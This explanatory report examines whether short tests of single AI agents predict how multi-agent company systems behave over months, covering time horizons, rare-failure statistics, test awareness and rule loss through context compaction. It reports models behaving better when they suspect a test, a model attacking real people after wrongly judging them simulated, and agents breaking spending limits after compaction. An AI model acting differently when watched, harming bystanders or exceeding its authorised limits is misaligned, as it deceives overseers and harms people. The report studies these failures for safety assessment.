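# Multi-agent AI systems in companies over weeks and months: predictability, safety and trustworthiness

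## What a multi-agent system in a company is, and the claim to be tested

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose outputs or shared files affect one another's actions. Companies use these systems to draft loan papers, write software and sort customer queries, and some run them for months. Most of the safety evidence about them comes from short tests of one agent at a time. How well that evidence applies to a group that has run for months depends on how the agents work and what they retain between jobs.

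### How one agent works

Every agent of this kind contains a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot look up an insurance policy or send a payment, so ordinary software around it, called a harness, does those things. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

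The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search of the policy database for a certain customer. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent, because the loop lets an agent try a different approach when the first one fails.

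A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. Nothing carries over from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into the context. Context length is limited, so on a long job the harness shortens or summarises the older parts, which is called compaction. Memory is whatever the harness stores outside the context, in a file or a database, and brings back later. A note that an agent stored in March can therefore affect a decision in June.

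### How companies join agents together

In one common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits up a job, gives the parts to worker agents and assembles what they return. Commercial coding tools work this way. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge, by reading and writing the same documents or code and responding to what the others have written. A handoff is any transfer of work or information from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues' definition counts ten running copies of one design as ten agents, since each copy has its own context.

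A hypothetical insurer handles 500 motor claims a day with four agents. (Reid and colleagues also use a claims pipeline as their example of a system that one organisation controls from end to end.) The intake agent turns forms, emails and photographs into a structured record. The assessment agent compares the record with the customer's policy and proposes a sum. The fraud-check agent compares the claim with earlier ones and marks it clear or suspicious. The payment agent sends the money through the company's finance software, and its instructions require a person to approve any payment above 5,000 dollars.

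The four agents are designed as a chain, but they also all read and write a shared notes file, with entries such as "this garage tends to send its invoice twice". Through that file the payment agent can affect what the intake agent does next week, so the pipeline is partly a group of peers.

### Some real systems and their sizes

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, runs one of the larger chains of agents on public record. The Business Times reported in a May 2026 interview with the bank's chief executive, reprinted on DBS's website, that up to 70 agents draft a credit memo, the document in which bank staff request approval for a corporate loan. A credit manager reviews the draft and makes the final decision. Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* gives the chain's size as roughly 70 to 80 agents. DBS caps the number of steps in a chain and checks the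 work between stages. It stores memory outside the model and passes in only what is new, which keeps costs down.

In August 2026 DBS extended the system from 150 pilot users to about 1,500 staff, according to The Asian Banker, which cites "more than 70 tasks" but gives no number of agents. Both counts may be right, but they suggest that the number of agents is a rough measure of size, since engineers could divide the same memo among ten agents or a hundred.

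Other company examples are looser still. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026), the newsletter writer Ben Lorica lists several hundred agents in production at AGCO, a maker of farm equipment, and about 20 for fleet safety and compliance at Grand Isle Shipyard. He doesn't indicate that either company's agents pass work to one another, so they may just be many separate agents. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, and this is true of the DBS figures too.

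Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 deliberate coordination between agents was rare. When firms did build chains of agents for customer service, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the customer's full original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. Worries about interacting agents therefore apply to fewer designed systems than one might infer from the headline numbers. However, agents that belong to different employees already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a company can end up with a multi-agent system that nobody planned.

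### Task horizon and deployment horizon

Two lengths of time are easy to confuse here. An agent's task horizon is a measure of how hard a job it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

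$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon at 50% success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% shrinks to less than 7 hours at 80%.

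*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

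The deployment horizon is the calendar time for which a system stays in operation, which might be six months for the insurer. A task horizon of 27 hours does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours, or that it will fail in the 28th. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, if a claim takes a human handler forty minutes, the pipeline does forty-minute tasks however long it stays in service, even though it would handle about 90,000 claims in six months at 500 a day.

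The METR figure is only a rough guide, even for a single claim. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR also warned against delegating every task shorter than the 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

Unlike the maths problems, the claims are no longer independent of one another once the agents keep notes. By claim number 60,000, the agents' shared file holds traces of earlier claims. If the agents had no memory or shared files, and the mix of claims stayed steady, six months of service would be close to one short task repeated, and the insurer could estimate the failure rate from a sample. Much of the difficulty in judging long deployments comes from what the agents carry over from earlier work.

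### Which tests cover which case

Tests therefore differ in how many agents they include and in how long those agents run with their memory intact.

| | Short: hours or days, from a fresh start | Long: weeks or months, with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Fixed sets of tasks with known answers; deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour | One agent running a simulated business through months of simulated time; the same probe task repeated at intervals during real service |
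| Several agents | The joined pipeline on sample cases; errors planted at a handoff; attempts to provoke a failure of the whole group | Simulated worlds left running; live use in stages, with monitoring |

METR's procedure belongs in the top left. METR runs each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in total. This typically takes one to two weeks or more, including checks for agents that cheated. Closely watched real deployments belong in the bottom right, as do simulated worlds such as Emergence World.

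"Long" in that table can mean that the system has handled many claims or that much time has passed. A simulator could push 90,000 claims through the pipeline in days, filling the notes file as much as six months of work would. But it would not reproduce changes that happen over those months, such as an update to the finance software or claimants learning what the fraud check lets through. For reasons like these, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and combining simulation with data from actual use.

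### Predictable, safe, trustworthy

Predictability is how well people can forecast a system's later behaviour, or at least the range of likely behaviours, from what they know now. A system is safe for a stated use if the harm it does, counting both frequency and severity, stays within acceptable limits. Trustworthiness is how far the evidence justifies relying on the system for a stated use and period.

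A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the payment agent pays every duplicate invoice. The insurer can forecast next month's loss almost to the dollar, so the pipeline is predictable but unsafe. Now suppose the assessment agent words its proposals differently each time and sometimes suggests odd sums, but a competent person checks every proposal before the insurer pays anything. Nobody can predict what the agent will write, yet the harm may stay small.

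Trustworthiness depends on what people know about a system as well as on the system itself. If the insurer has watched a pipeline for only two days, it does not yet have good reason to rely on it, even if the pipeline would in fact never make a bad payment. After a year of good records it might, even with the same software. Trustworthiness also depends on the use, since the same evidence may justify letting agents draft but not letting them pay. DBS draws the line roughly between those two uses. Its chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, told Computer Weekly that agents' capabilities were advancing about five times as fast as the means of controlling them, and that the bank had to close the gap before it allowed autonomy.

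### The claim and its four premises

The claim is that short tests of single agents are weak evidence about how a group of agents will behave months later. It rests on four premises.

1. Exposure. A short test covers too few cases to reveal failures that are rare but will probably turn up somewhere in 90,000 claims.
2. Drift. An agent's behaviour changes while it runs, in ways that nobody decided on, so a test in January describes a system that may no longer exist in June.
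3. Interaction. Agents that affect one another produce behaviour that tests of each agent alone do not show. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues puts this as a warning that a collection of safe agents need not be a safe collection.
4. Early observation does not settle the outcome. Even someone who watches the whole group through its first days cannot tell which of several courses it will take.

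Any one of the premises could be false while the others hold. For example, exposure is a problem even for a pipeline that never changes, and interaction can cause trouble in the first hour. Exposure calls for more test cases, drift for repeated tests, and interaction for tests of the joined pipeline. The premise about early observation would be the most damaging if true, because it applies even when the test runs the real, fully assembled system on its real work.

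The claim is limited in two ways. First, a failure in a short test is more informative than a success. If the payment agent ignores its 5,000-dollar limit on the first afternoon, the insurer has learned something important about the months ahead, but it learns far less from an afternoon without problems. Second, the insurer has less to forecast if its software enforces the rules. The 5,000-dollar limit exists only as a sentence in the payment agent's instructions. If the finance software itself refused larger payments without a person's approval, all four premises could be true and the insurer could still be sure that no single unapproved payment would exceed 5,000 dollars, though it couldn't put a limit on the number of small wrong payments.

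## How much a short test can show about rare failures

A hard limit in the finance software would stop any single large payment, but the insurer would still want to know how often its agents will make small wrong payments. It can estimate this by running the pipeline on sample claims and counting the mistakes. A test with no mistakes gives some information about the failure rate, but usually less than the insurer hopes.

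### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the pipeline mishandles each claim with the same probability $p$, and one claim has no effect on the next. The chance that $n$ claims in a row go well is then $(1-p)^n$. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of coming out clean, so a clean result is only weak evidence against that rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and a clean result all but rules it out. By convention, statisticians put the upper limit at the rate that would have given a clean test only a 5% chance:

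$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs is 0.3%. At that rate, a company that runs 20,000 jobs a month could expect up to 60 failures a month, and the insurer could mishandle 270 of its 90,000 claims in six months. The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But to be confident of no more than about one failure in those 90,000 claims, the insurer would need 270,000 clean test claims, three times as many as the pipeline will handle in service.

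The $n$ in the formula counts independent trials, and twenty runs of one claim are not twenty independent trials. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong" for METR's data. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in that data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected under independence. Repeating a task mostly confirms whether it suits the model. In the extreme case, where the claim alone decides the outcome, 1,000 runs on 50 claims count as only 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. A tester with a fixed number of runs therefore learns more about the overall failure rate from new claims than from repeats.

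### Small error rates in long jobs

The same formula gives the chance of finishing a long job without a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Errors compound in the same way across a chain of agents. If 70 agents, the number DBS reported for its credit memos, each did their part correctly 99% of the time and nobody caught the errors, about half of the memos would contain one. This may be why DBS checks the work between stages.

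Toby Ord of the University of Oxford turned this idea into a model of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the horizon at another success rate $q$, one solves $S(t) = q$, which gives $t = h \ln q / \ln 0.5$. For $q = 0.99$ this is about one seventieth of $h$. For METR's 27-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would therefore be about 23 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon little more than two minutes.

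Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Ord took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates in the same data fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people do recover from mistakes, but mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

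### Whether the models of 2026 still fit

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

in which $s$ sets the time scale and the shape $k$ sets whether the hazard falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$) as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, and most were near 0.6. (People came out at about 0.37.) For long tasks this is better news than a constant hazard, but for short tasks at high reliability it is much worse. Worked out for a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the candidate curves give these figures:

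| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull with $k = 0.6$ | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's form of curve with $\beta = 1$ | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |

The horizons from the two curves differ by about a factor of two at 80% success and by more than a factor of ten at 99%. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of that from METR's form of curve, and neither clearly fit the data better. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% success can therefore learn very little from the 27-hour figure about which tasks are short enough.

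The Weibull fit also does not necessarily describe how an agent works. If tasks of every length were an equal mix of two kinds, one with a half-life of 1 hour and the other with a half-life of 100 hours, average success would be 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within each kind, but the average curve flattens because the agent almost never completes long tasks of the harder kind. This can look as if the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task. Zhao proved that this ambiguity is general, so however precisely METR measures its curve, the curve alone cannot show that the hazard falls within a task.

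Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For most frontier models, the analyses suggested a rising hazard. In the newer version of the data, however, that result disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

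Even the rising hazard depends on the assumption that the first half-hour of a long task is as hard as a half-hour task on its own. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open-weight reasoning models, on an artificial task where a program could check every step. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the first half was always lower than when the models were asked for those steps alone. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. When Zhao gave one model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of the short task.

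This was a synthetic task with no tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents in companies. But anyone who measures a per-step error rate on short jobs and extrapolates to long ones may underestimate failures, because the steps may get harder as the job gets longer. The effect also gives the insurer a reason to split long work at points where it can check the intermediate result.

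### Why a month is not one long job

An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.999 has a 37% chance of a good result after 1,000 steps only if any error ruins the job and nothing repairs it. But agents sometimes notice that a search came back empty or that a program fails its tests, and try again. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.0001 and the chance of a good result rises to about 90%. A small improvement in self-correction can therefore matter more than a large improvement in accuracy at each step, and a test that counts only first attempts would miss the effect of self-correction.

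Errors also cluster. Suppose one job in a thousand contains a document that the agent misreads at every step, and all other jobs go perfectly. The average success rate per step is still 0.999, but 99.9% of jobs have no errors. Real systems presumably lie between this case and fully independent errors. Clustering leaves more jobs free of errors, but it makes the bad ones worse, since a second agent of the same design will probably misread the same document and approve the result.

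The compounding argument is weakest when people apply it to a whole month, because the insurer doesn't need a month without failures. At a 0.1% failure rate, the chance of getting through a month's 15,000 claims without any failure is about 3 in 10 million. The insurer needs the 15 or so expected failures to cost little and not affect other claims, as will be the case if each claim starts fresh. If the shared notes file carries a mistake from one claim into later ones, the arithmetic for long jobs applies again.

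### Different results from identical tests

An agent's chance of success on many tasks is neither 0 nor 1, so its score can differ each time it takes the same test, even if nothing about the agent has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automatic checks. They ran twelve configurations on the full set ten times each, for 60,000 runs in total. The configurations combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

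The scores of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In theory, the model then always picks the most likely next word, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which word that is. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or word fragments) and then slightly different plans, to search for a particular class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. It went on to search a single file in the first run and produced a broken patch, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

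Results varied more on individual tasks than in the total. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, the last figure would have been about 0.5%, so the agent was dependable on some tasks and solved others partly by luck. A company that lets such an agent try each job once will get both kinds of success, and a single test run does not distinguish them.

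Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical levels of noise, detecting a true change of 2 points takes about nine full repetitions of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. An insurer whose pipeline scores 95% in January and 93% in June therefore can't tell from those two test runs whether it has got worse. The three models tested were well behind the best of late 2026, and the stronger of them gave more consistent results, so newer agents may vary less. But both harnesses kept the full history of each run instead of using compaction, which is common in production systems and may add variation.

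### Older results from safety-critical software

Engineers met the problem of rare failures long before language models, in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a period of perfect operation. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After a time $t_0$ without failure, the probability of a further time $t$ without failure is

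$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after one week without failure, the odds of a second are even. The chance of 26 more such weeks is only 1 in 27, or about 4%. Regulators ask for roughly a billion hours without failure from critical aircraft software. To have even odds of that, an observer would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure.

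The formula is pessimistic for people who know something about the system in advance, as most buyers do. But Littlewood and Strigini found that a thousand hours of testing changes their estimate so little that, to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, they must more or less believe it before the test. A good track record elsewhere supports only modest beliefs. If ten earlier pipelines built by the same method all worked, and the observer started out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the eleventh will work is 11/12, and even that assumes it resembles the others. Repairing a fault can also introduce a new one, and only another long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

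Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a rare software failure in testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

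Their paper also describes an exception that applies to many business agents. The long test times apply to systems that handle many inputs per second and that testers can run only at normal speed. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought that few systems of interest to them would qualify. But a claims pipeline can run in many copies on simulated claims, and no insurer requires a failure rate as low as one in a billion, so whether a company can run 270,000 test claims may depend mainly on its budget.

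Someone would still have to judge whether the agents had handled each of the 270,000 claims correctly. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, and that the doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever judged the answers. By the rule of three, 1,000 apparently clean runs put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of wrong payments, but the bound rises to 0.6% if the judge misses half of all wrong payments. The right answer is usually well defined for a flight computer, whereas two experienced claims handlers may disagree about a fair settlement.

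They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier paper, since what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. The 1993 results show that the amount of testing has to grow in step with the reliability claimed, unless other evidence fills the gap. They do not rule out testing agents well enough for ordinary work. The results also assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changes over a mission, Butler and Finelli noted, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which makes the whole task harder.

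### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass/fail count hides the difference between a claim that goes well 99 times in 100 and one that always goes well, because the two usually look the same in a single run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced.

Jones and colleagues start with a few hundred or a thousand queries and estimate, for each one, the probability $p$ that the model responds with the bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so they convert each into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the values near zero. They then take the ten queries with the highest scores. For a wide class of distributions, extreme value theory predicts that in this tail the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit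 that line and extend it. From 1,000 queries they can estimate the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, and so how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment is likely to be.

Experiments with Claude models from 2024 used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, which is also the insurer's six-month volume. For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. Across the misuse tests of worst-query risk, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample. The largest deployments in the experiments were a thousand times the size of the test.

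This method can provide evidence about rare failures even when a test finds none. A factor of ten is a large margin for an insurer's budget, but that precision may be enough to tell a tolerable risk from an unacceptable one. Jones and colleagues could often read probabilities directly from the model, but testers of an agent that takes dozens of steps with tools would have to run each case many times. Running each of 900 claims 100 times would take 90,000 runs. The method would mainly reduce the number of realistic test claims needed, which may be scarcer than computing time. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one unusual claim can change its slope. Most importantly, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they do not. For example, a forecast based on the tail of January's claims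 would not account for a new kind of fraud that appeared in April.

### Agents that suspect a test

Ordinary software normally runs the same code whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model can detect signs of a test in its context, such as invented names or an unusually easy chance to misbehave, and some models reason explicitly that they may be in a test. A model could therefore behave differently on a sample than on the real claims, even if the two matched in every respect that the insurer checked.

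Anthropic's own audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that this happens often. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the audit found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It is therefore hard to treat the model's good behaviour in those tests as representative of how it behaves elsewhere. But the model may be far less likely to suspect a test when it handles a routine motor claim, so one would need to know how often it suspects one during real work. If it did so equally often there, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real work.

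Models from more than one developer show test awareness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour; cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether Mythos 5.2's choices became better or worse, or by how much.

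Two experiments from November 2026 measured an effect, with conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and admittedly tentative study, gave models a programming task on which they could cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If being tested had lowered the failure rate of the agents in the insurer's pipeline by a similar factor of five, the upper bound on their failure rate in real use after 1,000 clean runs would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Nobody has measured that factor for claims work, and a single programming task is weak evidence for estimating it.

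At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective of the test changed the success rate substantially in one direction, and stating a wrong objective changed it in the other. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. An agent's belief about that purpose may therefore matter more than whether it suspects a test, and a short test can make a system look either less safe or safer than it is.

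An agent can also mistake real life for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently carried out attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, if the insurer's payment agent breaks its limit in a test after reasoning that the claimant is fictional, the insurer should still count the failure, because the agent could make the same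 mistake about a real claimant.

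## Drift: how an agent's behaviour changes while it runs

The calculations for rare failures assume that the insurer's pipeline fails at the same rate in June as in January. Drift, a lasting change in a system's behaviour that nobody decided on, would make that assumption false. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the model, because an agent's output also depends on its context.

### What counts as drift

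If the payment agent catches every duplicate invoice from January through March and then pays an invoice twice in April, it has not necessarily drifted. It may always have had a one-in-fifty chance of missing a duplicate, and the insurer was lucky until April. The invoice may be the first from a garage that uses an unusual layout, which the agent would have misread on its first day too. Or a manager may have changed the agent's behaviour deliberately in March by telling it to stop checking invoices under 100 dollars.

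The insurer can separate these cases by replaying the April invoice 100 times with the agent's notes, instructions and software as they stood in January, and 100 times with them as they stand now. If the agent pays twice in 2 of the 100 runs with either setup, it has not drifted. If it pays twice in every run with both setups, the fault was there from the start. If it pays twice in 2 runs with the January setup and 40 with the current one, its behaviour has changed, and the insurer should be able to tell from its own records whether anyone ordered the change. The insurer can only run this test if it saved the January state and the vendor still offers the January model.

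### A growing context

As an agent works, its context gets longer at every step, so the instructions make up a smaller share of it. The agent also rereads its own earlier output, which can lead it to keep doing something it first did by chance. For example, if its first three reports were long-winded, the fourth probably will be too.

Sometimes an agent gets stuck on an intermediate step and loses track of its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search found her, but it ran three more searches on the same film. In a group of agents, a verifier kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, so the others kept revising them. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch for such detours and step in. On seven sets of search questions, it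 raised scores by 6.66 points with less than one intervention per task. Without the training, the gain was only 1.84 points.

Agents may be especially likely to stop following prohibitions as they run. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites an experiment by Gamage in which compliance with prohibitions fell as a conversation grew longer, while compliance with instructions to do something did not.

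This kind of drift ends when the job does. If the payment agent starts each claim with a fresh context, becoming long-winded on Tuesday doesn't affect its work on Wednesday. Drift matters more for agents that keep one conversation going for days, but they eventually fill their context, and the harness then has to compact it.

### Compaction

Compaction can delete a rule in a single step. A model usually writes the summary, and it can easily leave out a standing rule because the rule is old and irrelevant to the current task.

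Chen measured the effect in a controlled experiment called ConstraintRot. In each run, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless tasks, and then is asked to do something that would break the rule. The request contains all the data the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. A program then checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company.

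Five of the nine rules are "soft" company policies that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them. They forbid emails to outsiders, emails in languages other than English, status reports by email, database work outside one region and purchases above $100. The other four are "hard" safety norms that forbid deleting a production database, reading a secret access key, disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs.

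Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition. No model broke the rule while it was visible in full, but after one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs.

| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
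| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Two models did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary left out the rule and made the pending task look normal, but with only 27 runs in each cell, the difference may be due to chance.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the soft policies and by 6 for the hard norms, a ratio of 8.3. The 6 points correspond to only five violations in 84 runs, so the true ratio could easily be half or double that. It is much less doubtful that compaction affects the soft policies more. Training has taught the models to refuse most of the hard requests anyway, so losing the written rule makes little difference, whereas a spending limit exists only in the text. A vendor's evidence that its model won't leak social security numbers is therefore little help in predicting whether the model will respect an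 insurer's approval limit after a long run.

Further tests on GLM-5.1 suggested that the missing rule caused the violations, not the length of the context. The model committed no violations in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It violated the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

In Chen's results, how often an agent broke soft rules depended on both the model that wrote the summary and the agent that read it. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself. The results therefore only partly support Chen's conclusion that the failure comes from the model that writes the summary and not from the agent that reads it.

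The 30% figure also depends on the tight word limit Chen set for summaries. When summaries could run to 300 words, 88% of them kept the rule and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, only 23% kept it and the violation rate was 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, from zero to 78% over four successive rounds. An agent that works for weeks in one conversation may go through far more than four.

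The problem also occurs outside Chen's own harness. In trials of 20 runs each with DeepSeek-V4, the violation rate was 65% with a summarising memory built in LangGraph and 95% with the official summariser of LangMem, both common tools for building agents. It was 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages.

### How the claims pipeline could lose its payment limit

Whether compaction puts the insurer's 5,000-dollar limit at risk depends on where the harness keeps it. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, a block of fixed instructions that some harnesses always preserve. It raised violations by 50 points for rules given as a standing instruction from a user, by 45 for rules from a memory entry and by 33 for rules from a tool.

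Suppose the payment agent reads the limit in a policy document it opens at the start of each day. At ten in the morning a claim for 6,200 dollars arrives, and the agent correctly asks a person to approve it. By two in the afternoon the context is nearly full, so the harness replaces the morning's work with a summary that lists 240 claims paid, three waiting for bank details and one garage to call back. The summary is accurate but omits the limit. At three o'clock a claim for 7,400 dollars arrives. It has a proposed sum and has passed the fraud check, and the agent pays it without asking for approval.

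If ten claims a day exceed 5,000 dollars and half of them arrive after the compaction, five payments a day are at risk. Agents in Chen's experiment broke the spending limit in 43% of runs after compaction. At that rate, the insurer would make about two large payments a day without approval. The next morning, the agent opens the policy document again and follows it until the afternoon.

A test of 1,000 claims would miss this fault if the tester restarted the agent for each claim. The fault depends on how full the context is, so a tester who knew about compaction could fill the context on purpose and find the fault in an afternoon, without months of observation.

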